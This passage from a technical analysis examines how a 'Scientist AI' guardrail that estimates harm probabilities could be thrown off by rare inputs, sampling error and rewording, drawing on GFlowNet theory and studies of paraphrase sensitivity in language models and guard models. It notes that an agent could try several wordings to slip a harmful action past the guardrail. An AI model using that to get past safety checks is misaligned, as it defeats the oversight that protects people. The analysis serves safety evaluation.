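$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001.$$

The square root of this is 0.01, so a developer who looks only at the total would conclude that the Predictor is typically off by one percentage point, even though it is typically off by ten on the unusual wordings. An underestimate of that size could put the estimate below the refusal threshold of 0.01 when the actual harm probability is more than ten times that threshold.

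More generally, if the overall mean squared error is $L$ and a group of queries has a share $w$ of the weight, the group's root-mean-square error can be as large as $\sqrt{L/w}$. With $L = 0.0001$ and a group that makes up one query in 10,000, this limit is 1, so the low overall loss does not rule out even the largest possible error in the group. To keep the error on the 1 per cent group below 0.005, the developers would need an overall loss of at most $0.01 \times 0.005^2 = 0.00000025$, which is 400 times smaller than $0.0001$.

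Training also tends to push errors towards rare queries when a network has limited capacity, because an improvement on the most common 99 per cent of queries lowers the loss 99 times as much as an equal improvement on the other 1 per cent. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) defines a separate loss at each observation and lets the developer choose how much weight each loss gets. Changing these weights can make the network more accurate on some inputs and less accurate on others.

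*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement of this unevenness. A prior-data fitted network takes a table of labelled examples and an unlabelled row, and outputs probabilities for the missing label. Developers train it on huge numbers of synthetic tables so that its output approximates the exact Bayesian prediction. Hülskamp and colleagues generated labels with small random neural networks, for which long MCMC runs can closely approximate the exact prediction. For each of 512 test tasks, they ran 24 chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. They computed the divergence between the MCMC prediction and the trained network's prediction at every input.

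On average the network was very close to the reference, but the remaining divergence was concentrated in a minority of inputs. The worst 10 per cent of inputs accounted for 60 to 66 per cent of it when the table held 64 labelled examples, and for over 80 per cent when it held 1,024 or more. The worst 10 per cent of whole tasks accounted for at most a third, so the divergence depended much more on the input than on the table. Most of the worst inputs lay near the boundary between the two possible labels. The MCMC chains also disagree most there, so the error at any single input is uncertain, although the network's total error was several times that of the reference.

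Hülskamp and colleagues also found that the network was well calibrated overall, meaning that it was neither overconfident nor underconfident on average across inputs. A network can be well calibrated in this sense and still make large errors on individual inputs. Suppose that half of all queries have a harm probability of 0.001, half have 0.055, and a Predictor always answers 0.028. Harm then follows 2.8 per cent of its answers, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong on every query.

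More training may not remove the unevenness. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in random seeds and training data, and compared their answers on real datasets. For one architecture, the rate at which two networks chose different labels fell quickly up to about 10,000 synthetic training tables, but only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent beyond that. Increasing the network from 1.5 to 9 million parameters lowered the rate from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent. Hülskamp and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining disagreements involve inputs that are rare in the training distribution and so contribute little to the loss.

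Other recent studies are consistent with this, though most report average errors. *LinearPFN* (2026) tests a network that estimates the coefficients of linear models, using 2,299 datasets small enough for an exact posterior. The exact posterior had a root-mean-square error of 0.050, and the network's was 0.015 higher. In *CogFormer* (2026), a network trained for a whole family of cognitive models had errors within about 15 per cent of those of a network trained for one model, and more simulated training data could reduce the difference. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) compares a single network with MCMC on several datasets. On some, the two posteriors overlapped almost perfectly. On at least two others, the network's posterior was so inaccurate that reweighting its samples, a standard correction, could not fix it. In one of these, the MCMC posterior lay in the tails of the prior,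 where simulated training examples are scarce.

Errors at rare inputs can also spread if a system feeds the network's outputs into further calculations, as a Scientist AI with an Explainer would. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) study a sampler that repeatedly uses a network's output to choose its next input. They prove that the network's average error under the correct distribution can be arbitrarily small while the sampler's long-run results are almost entirely wrong. In their example, the network is inaccurate only at values that are rare under the correct distribution, but its errors keep the sampler from leaving those values, so the sampler spends most of its time there.

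This is a worst case, and the practical results were much better. On a model of 256,416 pupils' mathematics scores, a classifier distinguished the sampler's estimates of the main parameters from those of an exact method with 50.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. For all parameters together, including those for individual schools, the accuracy was 76.4 per cent.

### Why a rare danger is easily lost

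Harm often depends on a theory with little weight, and some training objectives hardly penalize a network for dropping such a theory. In the two-theory example, suppose the network puts all its weight on the safe theory. The dangerous theory then has $q = 0$ and contributes nothing to the sum, so the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = 1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.97} \approx 0.030 \text{ nats}.$$

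The harm estimate falls from 0.028 to 0.001. In general, dropping a theory of weight $w$ increases the loss by $-\ln(1-w)$, which is roughly $w$ when $w$ is small. The increase is the same whether the dropped theory predicts a hospital blackout or a slow printer.

Reversing the roles of the two distributions changes this. The opposite divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)},$$

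counts each theory by its correct weight. The term for the dangerous theory is $0.03 \ln (0.03/q)$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The table compares the two directions as the network gives the dangerous theory less and less weight.

| Weight given to the dangerous theory | Harm estimate | $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (correct) | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
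| 0.01 | 0.00999 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | 0.026 | 0.073 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.030 | 0.280 |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.030 | infinite |

The opposite direction thus rules out a complete omission. But its penalty for the smaller error in the second row is only 0.013 nats, and that error is already enough to take the harm estimate below the threshold.

Some amortized systems do train in this direction. Hülskamp and colleagues show that it follows from the log loss, which penalizes a network by $-\ln q$ of the outcome that occurred. If the outcomes come from the correct distribution, the average loss exceeds its minimum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$. With the two theories, about three training draws in a hundred would come from the dangerous one, and each would carry a heavy penalty if the network had given that theory almost no weight. A theory with a weight of one in a million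 would be drawn about once in a million times, so a shorter training run might never penalize the network for neglecting it.

The protection is also weaker if the objective compares final answers instead of weights on theories. The Predictor outputs a probability of harm, and even the safe theory puts that at 0.001, not zero. If the correct answer is 0.028 and the Predictor gives 0.001, the opposite divergence between the two answers is

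$$0.028\,\ln\frac{0.028}{0.001} + 0.972\,\ln\frac{0.972}{0.999} \approx 0.067 \text{ nats}.$$

This is finite, and less than three times the 0.024 nats that the original direction would give for the same mistake. Either direction would satisfy the requirement that Bengio and colleagues place on the training objective, so it doesn't determine how heavily training would penalize a missed danger.

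## Where the wording of a query enters the calculation

Rewording a query can cause an estimation error only at a step where a network reads the query. A system could draw its theories from the data before any query arrives, or a network could read the query before deciding which theories to consider. The Scientist AI papers of 2024, 2025 and 2026 differ on this, though all three cite work on GFlowNets as a way of sampling.

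### How a GFlowNet samples theories

A GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, builds an object through a series of random steps. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until the network produces each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. For theories, the score is the prior weight times the probability that the theory gave to the records:

$$R(\tau) = P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D_n).$$

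If a theory is easy to compute with, a program can compute this score for that theory alone, without the sum over all theories that the posterior weight requires.

Deleu, Góis, Emezue and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to causal graphs in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. An arrow in such a graph means that one variable directly influences another, and the arrows cannot form a loop. The network starts with a graph that has no arrows, adds one arrow at a time, and may stop after any of them. A computer can score all 29,281 possible graphs of five variables, but ten variables allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$, so sampling is the only practical option.

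In a small example, a theory about the hospital may contain an arrow for "the update restarts the power controller" and another for "restarting the controller cuts the power". The harm probability is 0.9 if the theory contains both arrows and 0.001 otherwise.

| Theory | Score | Correct sampling probability |
|---|---|---|
| no arrows | 60 | 0.60 |
| restart arrow only | 25 | 0.25 |
| power-cut arrow only | 12 | 0.12 |
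| both arrows | 3 | 0.03 |

The theory with both arrows has weight 0.03, so the correct harm estimate is again 0.028. The network can add the two arrows in either order. If each order had probability 0.03, the network would generate the theory with probability 0.06, twice its weight.

To avoid this double counting, a GFlowNet uses a second set of probabilities, for taking an object apart. Let $s_0$ be the empty graph and $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ the stages of one construction, or trajectory, that ends in the theory $\tau$. (The decision to stop counts as the last step, and undoing it has probability 1.) Write $P_F$ for the probability of a building step and $P_B$ for the probability of the step that undoes it. The trajectory balance equation is

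$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{m} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{m} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t),$$

where $Z$ is a single number that training also has to learn.

In the example, suppose $P_B$ removes either arrow first with probability 0.5. The right side is then $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ for each of the two orders. With $Z = 100$, each order must have probability 0.015, for a total of 0.03. The network gives one order this probability by adding the restart arrow with probability 0.265 and then the power-cut arrow with probability 0.0566.

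If the equation holds on every trajectory, the network samples correctly. To see why, add up the equation over all trajectories that end in the same theory $\tau$. The left side becomes $Z$ times the total probability $q(\tau)$ that the network builds $\tau$. On the right side, the products of $P_B$ add up to one, because anyone who takes $\tau$ apart at random must follow one of these trajectories back to the start. Therefore

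$$Z\,q(\tau) = R(\tau).$$

The probabilities $q(\tau)$ sum to one over all theories, so $Z$ must equal the sum of all the scores. Each $q(\tau)$ is therefore the theory's score divided by that sum, which is exactly the posterior weight $w_\tau$, and nobody had to compute the sum in advance.

Training penalizes any mismatch between the two sides with the loss

$$\left( \ln \frac{Z \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(\tau) \prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)} \right)^2.$$

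### Why the samples can still be wrong

The proof requires zero loss on every trajectory, but a finite training run visits only some of them, and which ones it visits matters greatly when the danger is rare. Suppose the network adds the second arrow a tenth as often as it should, in both orders, so that it builds the dangerous theory 0.3 per cent of the time. The loss on each of the two dangerous trajectories is $(\ln 0.1)^2 \approx 5.3$. If training uses only trajectories that the network generates, three in a thousand are dangerous, and the average loss is about 0.02. If training uses the five possible trajectories equally often, the average loss is about 2.1, and the error is easy to notice.

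In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues count this freedom to choose trajectories as an advantage of GFlowNets, since training can concentrate on places where the approximation is poor. But the developers have to know where those places are, which is hard if the network has never built the relevant theories. As a partial answer, Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system score every existing scientific theory, so that it doesn't overlook ideas people have already had. This would probably do little to reveal a hazard that depends on how one hospital's controller is wired.

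They also describe a subtler failure, in which the network finds roughly the right theory but gets details wrong, so parts of the theory are slightly inconsistent with one another. Deleu and colleagues reported accurate approximations on their graphs, but those graphs were small compared with a theory of the world.

Even a perfectly trained network only reproduces the score it is given. That score depends on $P_\tau(D_n)$, which the system's own inference network may have to estimate in the 2025 proposal. If the estimate is ten times too low for the dangerous theory, the theory's score is 0.3 instead of 3. A GFlowNet with zero loss would then sample the theory about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the training loss would not reveal the error.

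### Drawing theories from the data alone

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues keep the query out of the choice of theories. The system averages over theories as in the exact sum, but with the sampler's probabilities $q(\tau)$ in place of the posterior weights:

$$Q(H \mid x) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,P_\tau(H \mid x).$$

Since $q(\tau)$ doesn't depend on $x$, if two contexts $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent, and each theory gives them the same harm probability, then

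$$Q(H \mid x) - Q(H \mid x') = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\bigl[P_\tau(H \mid x) - P_\tau(H \mid x')\bigr] = 0.$$

The harm estimate is the same under both wordings, however bad the sampler is. If the sampler gives the dangerous theory a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.03, the estimate is 0.00999 either way, and the guardrail wrongly allows the update. An agent gains nothing by rewording its request, because the error is the same for every wording.

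The same goes for the cautious rule in the 2024 paper, which takes the highest harm probability among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the dangerous theory qualifies at its correct weight of 0.03, and the harm estimate is 0.9. If the sampler gives it a weight of 0.01, it drops out of the plausible set and the estimate falls to 0.001 for every wording. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior itself, and this sudden drop shows one reason.

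The argument assumes that a theory can take the query as input without anyone having to interpret it. That was true of the simulation in the 2024 paper, where a formula gave the harm probability of each action. A query in English first has to be translated into something the theory can use. If a network translates it, the calculation again depends on the wording.

Suppose the translating network understands one wording of the update perfectly. Under another, it puts a probability of 0.7 on a harmless action, for which every theory gives a harm probability of 0.001. The sampler has the correct weights, and yet the estimate under the second wording is

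$$0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times (0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.001) \approx 0.0091.$$

The guardrail, with its threshold of 0.01, allows the update. Drawing more theories wouldn't help, because the misreading affects the prediction of each one.

In the 2024 setup, a theory can predict the state of the world after an action, and a separate step, which may also use a network, then judges whether that state is harmful. Bengio and colleagues mention that a language model could make this judgment, perhaps unreliably. They leave open how to turn a safety rule written in natural language into a variable with well-defined probabilities, but they point to a proposal to learn a distribution over formal interpretations of the rule. Such a distribution would let a doubtful interpretation raise the harm estimate, but a network would still have to produce the distribution from the rule's wording.

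### Noise from a finite number of draws

A system that averages over sampled theories also has Monte Carlo error, which varies randomly from run to run. In 100 independent draws, the probability of missing a theory with a weight of 1 per cent is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing a theory of weight $w$ at least once, the system needs about $3/w$ draws, which is 300 for a weight of 1 per cent and three million for a weight of one in a million.

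This noise can look like a wording effect. Take a sampler with exactly the right weights, 0.97 and 0.03, and let it make 100 draws. If $k$ of them are the dangerous theory, the estimate is

$$0.001 + 0.899 \times \frac{k}{100}.$$

One dangerous draw gives an estimate of only 0.00999, so the guardrail allows the update if $k$ is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 0.195. Two equivalent queries with separate draws will therefore get opposite decisions about 31 per cent of the time. The same query asked twice would get opposite decisions just as often, so a single pair of conflicting answers doesn't show that the wording affected the decision.

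More draws reduce the noise fairly quickly in this example. With 1,000 draws, the dangerous theory should come up about 30 times, and the guardrail allows the update only if the theory comes up ten times or fewer. The probability of that is below one in 10,000. Drawing the theories once and reusing them for all queries would also make the noise the same for every wording.

### Letting the sampler read the query

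A complete theory of the world is probably too large to generate, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. They suggest using partial explanations, much as people imagine what could go wrong before they take a risk. For the hospital, a partial explanation should be about controllers and generators. Choosing a relevant explanation requires reading the query, which is a good reason to let the sampler see it.

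The sampler can also look for danger deliberately. Suppose its score for a theory is $R(\tau)\,P_\tau(H \mid x)$, the ordinary score times the harm probability. With the posterior weights in place of $R(\tau)$, the safe theory scores $0.97 \times 0.001 = 0.00097$ and the dangerous one scores $0.03 \times 0.9 = 0.027$. A correct sampler would draw the dangerous theory about 97 per cent of the time, instead of 3 per cent. (Because the draws now favour harm, their plain average would greatly overstate it.) The total of the new scores is also informative, because dividing it by the total of the ordinary scores gives

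$$\frac{\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,P_\tau(H \mid x)}{\sum_\tau R(\tau)} = P_n(H \mid x),$$

which is the exact harm probability. A GFlowNet learns such a total as its number $Z$, so in principle it could learn the answer together with the relevant theories. The 2024 paper proposes a related technique for finding a cautious theory quickly, which is to sample at a low "temperature" so that high-scoring theories come up even more often.

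$Z$ and all the step probabilities now depend on $x$, so trajectory balance becomes a separate set of equations for each query. Zero loss under one wording carries over to another only to the extent that the network generalizes.

Suppose a sampler is meant to draw theories with their posterior weights, and it does so under the first wording. Under the second, it draws the dangerous theory 0.3 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. The estimate falls from 0.028 to

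$$0.997 \times 0.001 + 0.003 \times 0.9 \approx 0.004,$$

and the guardrail allows the update. More draws make this worse in one respect. With 10,000 of them the noise shrinks to about 0.0005, so repeated runs agree closely on a wrong answer.

A program can correct the bias if it has the score of each sampled theory and the probability with which the sampler drew it. It gives the dangerous theory ten times its usual weight in the average, because the sampler draws it a tenth as often as it should. This works with enough draws, but with 100 draws the sampler misses the theory about 74 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 0.001. In the remaining runs the estimate is about 0.086 or higher, well above the correct value.

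Language models bring in wording through the score as well. Hu, Jain, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, used GFlowNet training to make a language model sample hidden pieces of text, such as the reasoning that leads from a question to an answer. The score of a piece of reasoning $z$ is the probability that the original language model gives to the question $x$, the reasoning and the answer $y$ written out together. Text written from left to right can come about in only one order, so every $P_B$ is 1 and trajectory balance reduces to

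$$Z(x, y) \prod_{t} P_F(z_t \mid x, y, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}) = P_{\text{LM}}(x, z, y).$$

The right side is the probability of a string, which differs even between perfect synonyms. A sampler with zero loss would therefore keep the original model's sensitivity to wording. A Scientist AI could avoid this by building its score from the probabilities that statements are true.

### A network that answers from the words

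The 2025 proposal combines a sampler that depends only on the data with a network that takes the query as input. Each sample from the world model specifies which statements are true in an imagined case and which of them cause others. The inference machine trains on these samples and learns to answer queries directly, without sampling any theories when a query arrives.

A simple version of the training shows why this can work. Suppose the world model simulates 1,000 updates, 970 from the safe theory and 30 from the dangerous one. On average, $970 \times 0.001 + 30 \times 0.9 \approx 28$ end in a blackout. A network that predicts the outcome from the words "install the update" alone minimizes its expected log loss by outputting 0.028. This output averages over both theories and everything else the query leaves open, without the network computing a sum.

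Suppose the simulated cases describe the update in one way 990 times and in another way 10 times. The chance that none of those 10 ends in a blackout is 75 per cent. If none does, the 10 examples alone would probably teach the network that the update is safe. It can still estimate the risk correctly under the rarer wording if it has learned that the two descriptions mean the same thing. So even if the world model has the correct weights, the inference machine can add a different error for each wording.

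Bengio and colleagues use logical statements to separate the probability of an event from the probability of its description. This defines the correct answer, but a trained network still has to find it from a string of words. In the 2025 proposal, they describe the network's immediate answers as intuitive and not always coherent, so they add a sampler for difficult queries. At run time, a GFlowNet objective could guide the search for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about a given question and answer, much as Hu and colleagues sampled reasoning.

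The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues no longer samples whole theories in a separate stage. For a fast answer, the Predictor responds to the query directly. It keeps no record of earlier queries, so it can't detect that it has just answered the same question in other words. For a slower answer, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are and what would follow from them.

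| Proposal | What the sampler draws | Where a network reads the query | Place of GFlowNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | theories, from the data alone | nowhere, unless the query needs interpreting | among the cited methods for sampling theories |
| 2025 | theories from the data, plus explanations for single queries | inference machine and run-time sampler | a main candidate for theories, answers and explanations |
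| 2026 | intermediate statements for single queries | Predictor and Explainer | cited as earlier work, with no requirement to use them |

The 2026 paper requires aiming at the exact posterior. A GFlowNet objective is one way to do this, and the paper cites Deleu and colleagues for an early implementation. It also cites Hu and colleagues among the work on chains of thought that the Explainer resembles.

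### What the Explainer changes

An intermediate statement $z$ splits the harm probability into two cases. By the law of total probability, a coherent Predictor satisfies

$$Q(H \mid x) = Q(z \mid x)\,Q(H \mid x, z) + Q(\neg z \mid x)\,Q(H \mid x, \neg z).$$

The first product is the probability that $z$ and $H$ are both true, and the second is the probability that $H$ is true and $z$ is false. Together they cover every way harm can happen, whatever $z$ is, so with a coherent Predictor it doesn't matter which statement the Explainer proposes. The same holds if the Explainer proposes several statements, because each one splits the existing cases again.

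For the hospital, let $z$ be "The update shuts down the power controller", with $Q(z \mid x) = 0.03$. The harm probability is 0.9 if $z$ is true and 0.001 if it is false, so the weighted average is 0.028. Splitting the cases by an irrelevant statement, such as "The update changes the colour of the login screen", should also give 0.028. The Explainer would therefore not improve a coherent Predictor's estimate, and sampling the truth values would only add noise.

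Bengio and colleagues describe the Predictor's fast answers as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution" and say that in practice $Q$ will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. The Explainer is useful because some questions are easier than others. In their example, a mathematical conjecture is hard to judge directly but easier to judge with a good proof sketch.

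If the Predictor is incoherent, the result can depend on which statements the Explainer proposes. Suppose the Predictor's direct answer for the update is 0.004 because it accounts for the controller only when a statement mentions it. If the Explainer proposes a statement about the login screen, the Predictor still gives 0.004 in both cases, so the average is also 0.004. If the Explainer proposes a statement about the controller, the Predictor gives the correct probabilities and the average is 0.028.

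The Explainer reads the query too, so wording can influence what it proposes. Say it mentions the controller in 90 per cent of its samples under one wording and in 20 per cent under another, and the login screen in the rest. The averages over many samples are

$$0.9 \times 0.028 + 0.1 \times 0.004 \approx 0.026,$$

$$0.2 \times 0.028 + 0.8 \times 0.004 \approx 0.009.$$

The guardrail blocks the update under the first wording and allows it under the second, even though the Predictor always returned the same output for the same query.

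Bengio and colleagues argue that explanations should make errors like this harder, because an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must violate the consistency of the probabilities involved, and the training objective penalizes that. They conclude that a chain of reasoning can't be plausible at every step and still reach a harmful conclusion without increasing the training loss. This seems right for a chain with a bad step, but the explanation about the login screen has no bad step in that sense. Its probabilities agree with one another and with the direct answer, and its only flaw is that it leaves out the controller. The objective still penalizes the answer of 0.004 for differing from the posterior, but the average loss can be low despite such errors on rare wordings.

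Training the Explainer on the 2025 proposal's criterion, that an explanation should reduce uncertainty about the answer, would help it find the right statement, which here is the one about the controller. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question. If the probability of yes is $p$, the entropy is $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.128 nats at $p = 0.028$. Learning whether the controller will shut down lowers it to 0.017 nats on average, while learning the colour of the login screen doesn't lower it at all.

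However, the Predictor's own probabilities would determine how much incentive the Explainer has to mention the danger. If a certain wording makes the Predictor give the shutdown a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.03, the expected reduction falls from about 0.110 nats to 0.016. The Explainer then has only a seventh of the incentive, exactly when the Predictor underestimates the danger.

The 2026 paper also requires the Explainer to include a claim among the intermediate statements whenever a query reports that someone made it. For example, if the query is "The contractor wrote that the update is safe", the Explainer must propose "The update is safe". This keeps a reported claim from being treated as a fact. Wording still has an influence, because the same string of words serves as both the content of the claim and the name of the statement.

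Suppose the Explainer proposes the statement about the controller every time. The Predictor must still estimate $Q(z \mid x)$ from the original description of the update. If it gives 0.01 under one wording, the harm estimate is 0.00999 and the guardrail allows the action. The other two probabilities are also conditioned on $x$, but a clear statement about the controller may matter so much more than the description that the description's wording hardly affects them. In that favourable case, wording matters mainly when the Predictor judges whether the update shuts down the controller, which is a fairly simple question. A long chain of statements gives the network more chances to make an error, unless each statement makes the remaining questions correspondingly easier.

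The design also reintroduces Monte Carlo error because it samples the truth values of the statements from the Predictor. With one statement, a program could evaluate both cases, but ten statements have 1,024 combinations of truth values, so sampling soon becomes necessary. If a guardrail has time for 20 samples and the controller shuts down in 3 per cent of them on average, there is a 54 per cent chance that none includes the shutdown. The estimate is then 0.001, even if the Explainer proposed the right statement and the Predictor judged it correctly.

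## What existing models show about sensitivity to wording

None of the three Scientist AI proposals reports a trained Predictor, so they contain no measurements of how its estimates would vary with wording. Language models are the closest substitute because, like a Predictor, a language model is one network that answers every query from the query's text.

Existing models are imperfect evidence because developers don't train them to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and because ordinary questions in English have no near-exact reference like the MCMC runs that Hülskamp and colleagues used. Researchers can therefore show that two answers disagree, and sometimes which one is false, but not how far a probability is from its correct value.

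### Questions with one correct answer

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, common sense and reading comprehension. Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote five rewordings of each question. The answer options stayed in the same order, and the models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling could not change the results. Across the six versions, the average model changed its answer at least once on 15 to 30 per cent of questions, depending on the test.

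Some of those rewordings may have changed the question. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning but left manual checks to future work. They point out that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth rewording. That suggests the later rewordings were no worse than the earlier ones, though both could differ in meaning from the original.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took more care to check that rewordings kept the original meaning. The study used 2,781 questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings and then checked that each asked for the same information as the original. The study kept a rewording only if a second model judged that it and the original implied each other, and if the two didn't share too many words. Five people then judged about 1,250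 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the test.

The 13 models again answered without random sampling. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent correctly in the original wording. Taking the majority verdict across all wordings of each question gave 38.4 per cent, which looks perfectly stable. But the majority verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording for 13.9 per cent of the questions, and the verdicts were not unanimous for 29.7 per cent. About as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the changes cancelled out in the total. (A verdict can be "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer.)

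The 29.7 per cent figure depends partly on the number of wordings, since each extra wording is another chance for a stray verdict. If a model gave a stray verdict independently on 2 per cent of wordings, about 17 per cent of questions with nine wordings would have at least one. A user who asks once would get a stray verdict 2 per cent of the time, but an agent that could try all nine wordings, and benefited from a stray verdict, would find one on about 17 per cent of questions.

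Even careful checks let some bad paraphrases through. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to agree that two versions were equivalent, the disagreement between original and majority verdicts on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. For the weaker Llama 3 8B, it barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That seems right for Llama, but between a third and a half of the apparent inconsistency in the two GPT-4.1 models may have come from faulty paraphrases.

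### From answers to probabilities

Whether a model's answer changes is a poor measure of how much its probability changes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, its answer flips although the probability has barely changed. In the hospital example, the estimate falls from 0.028 to 0.00999, which reverses the guardrail's decision, but "no" is the more probable answer under both wordings. The flip rates above can therefore overstate or understate the wording effect that matters for a guardrail.

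In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of a set of conclusions from medical abstracts, which made 18,366 sentences in all. Seven models then classified each sentence as claiming a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. For every pair of versions of a conclusion, the researchers used KL divergence to measure how much each model's probabilities for the four options differed.

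Four models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) gave all the options almost equal probabilities. Nearly flat distributions are always close to one another, so these models had divergences below 0.15 nats even though their slight preferences changed with the wording. The correlation between their probabilities for two versions was below 0.2.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters concentrated more of its probability on a single option. Its probabilities correlated above 0.71 across versions, yet the divergence was above 0.5 nats. A few complete reversals could explain both numbers. If a model moves a probability of 0.97 from one option to another and leaves 0.01 on each of the rest, the divergence is about 4.4 nats. One such reversal in nine comparisons would give an average of about 0.5 nats.

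None of the seven models could do the task well. The Qwen model usually gave its answer a probability above 0.95 but was right only 33 per cent of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing or worse. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about how a model that can do the task would behave. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also shuffled the answer options for each question, so part of the divergence may come from the order of the options.

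Forecasting is closer to what a Predictor would do, because the model has to state how likely an event is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, took questions about future events from prediction markets and news articles. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and a further model call rejected those that didn't match. To score a disagreement, Paleka and colleagues treat the two probabilities as betting prices and compute the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both. If two equivalent statements get probabilities $p$ and $q$, their formula gives

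$$-2 \ln\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right).$$

The profit is zero if $p$ and $q$ are equal. A pair fails the check if the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 56 per cent of the pairs from prediction markets and 53 per cent of those from the news. Its average profit on the market questions was 0.07, about the profit from probabilities of 0.50 and 0.75.

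These disagreements are large, but wording may not account for all of them. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster's probability for the same question also varies from run to run, and the failure rate doesn't separate this variation from the effect of wording. The check is also lenient about rare events. The hospital estimates of 0.028 and 0.00999 give a guaranteed profit of only 0.0046, so the pair would pass, even though one estimate blocks the update and the other allows it.

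A model can give consistent forecasts across wordings and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that always answers 50 per cent passes every paraphrase check. Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation between paraphrase violations and forecasting error across models, and found that it was 0.57 on the market questions but only 0.13 on the news questions.

### Models that judge harm

Developers use small language models, called guard models, to screen the output of larger ones. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six of them. Each reads a response and returns a score, which is the probability that the response is safe. A small Qwen model paraphrased the responses and discarded any paraphrase it judged to differ in meaning. The table gives the percentage of responses for which at least one paraphrase moved the score across 0.5, grouped by the original response's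 score.

| Guard model | Rated unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Rated safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

The first column is worrying because between a third and three quarters of the responses that a guard model confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that was labeled safe. However, round values like 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that there were few such responses, so the exact percentages mean little.

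The paraphrases are a bigger problem. Of the pairs in a standard set of sentence pairs that the Qwen model accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64 per cent very similar. Some of the published examples also differ in meaning. Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in." a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." a score of 0.90, but the first sentence shuts out everybody and the second only people without permission, so a good classifier might well score them differently. The flip rates in the table therefore probably overstate error.

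Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand and had the larger Llama Guard score them as replies to many prompts. Every refusal had an average safety score of at least 0.959. Yet for 13 of the 19 rewordings, the score on at least one prompt differed by more than 0.87 from the standard refusal's score. The average shifts were therefore small, but a few were nearly as large as possible. Hülskamp and colleagues also found errors concentrated in a minority of inputs.

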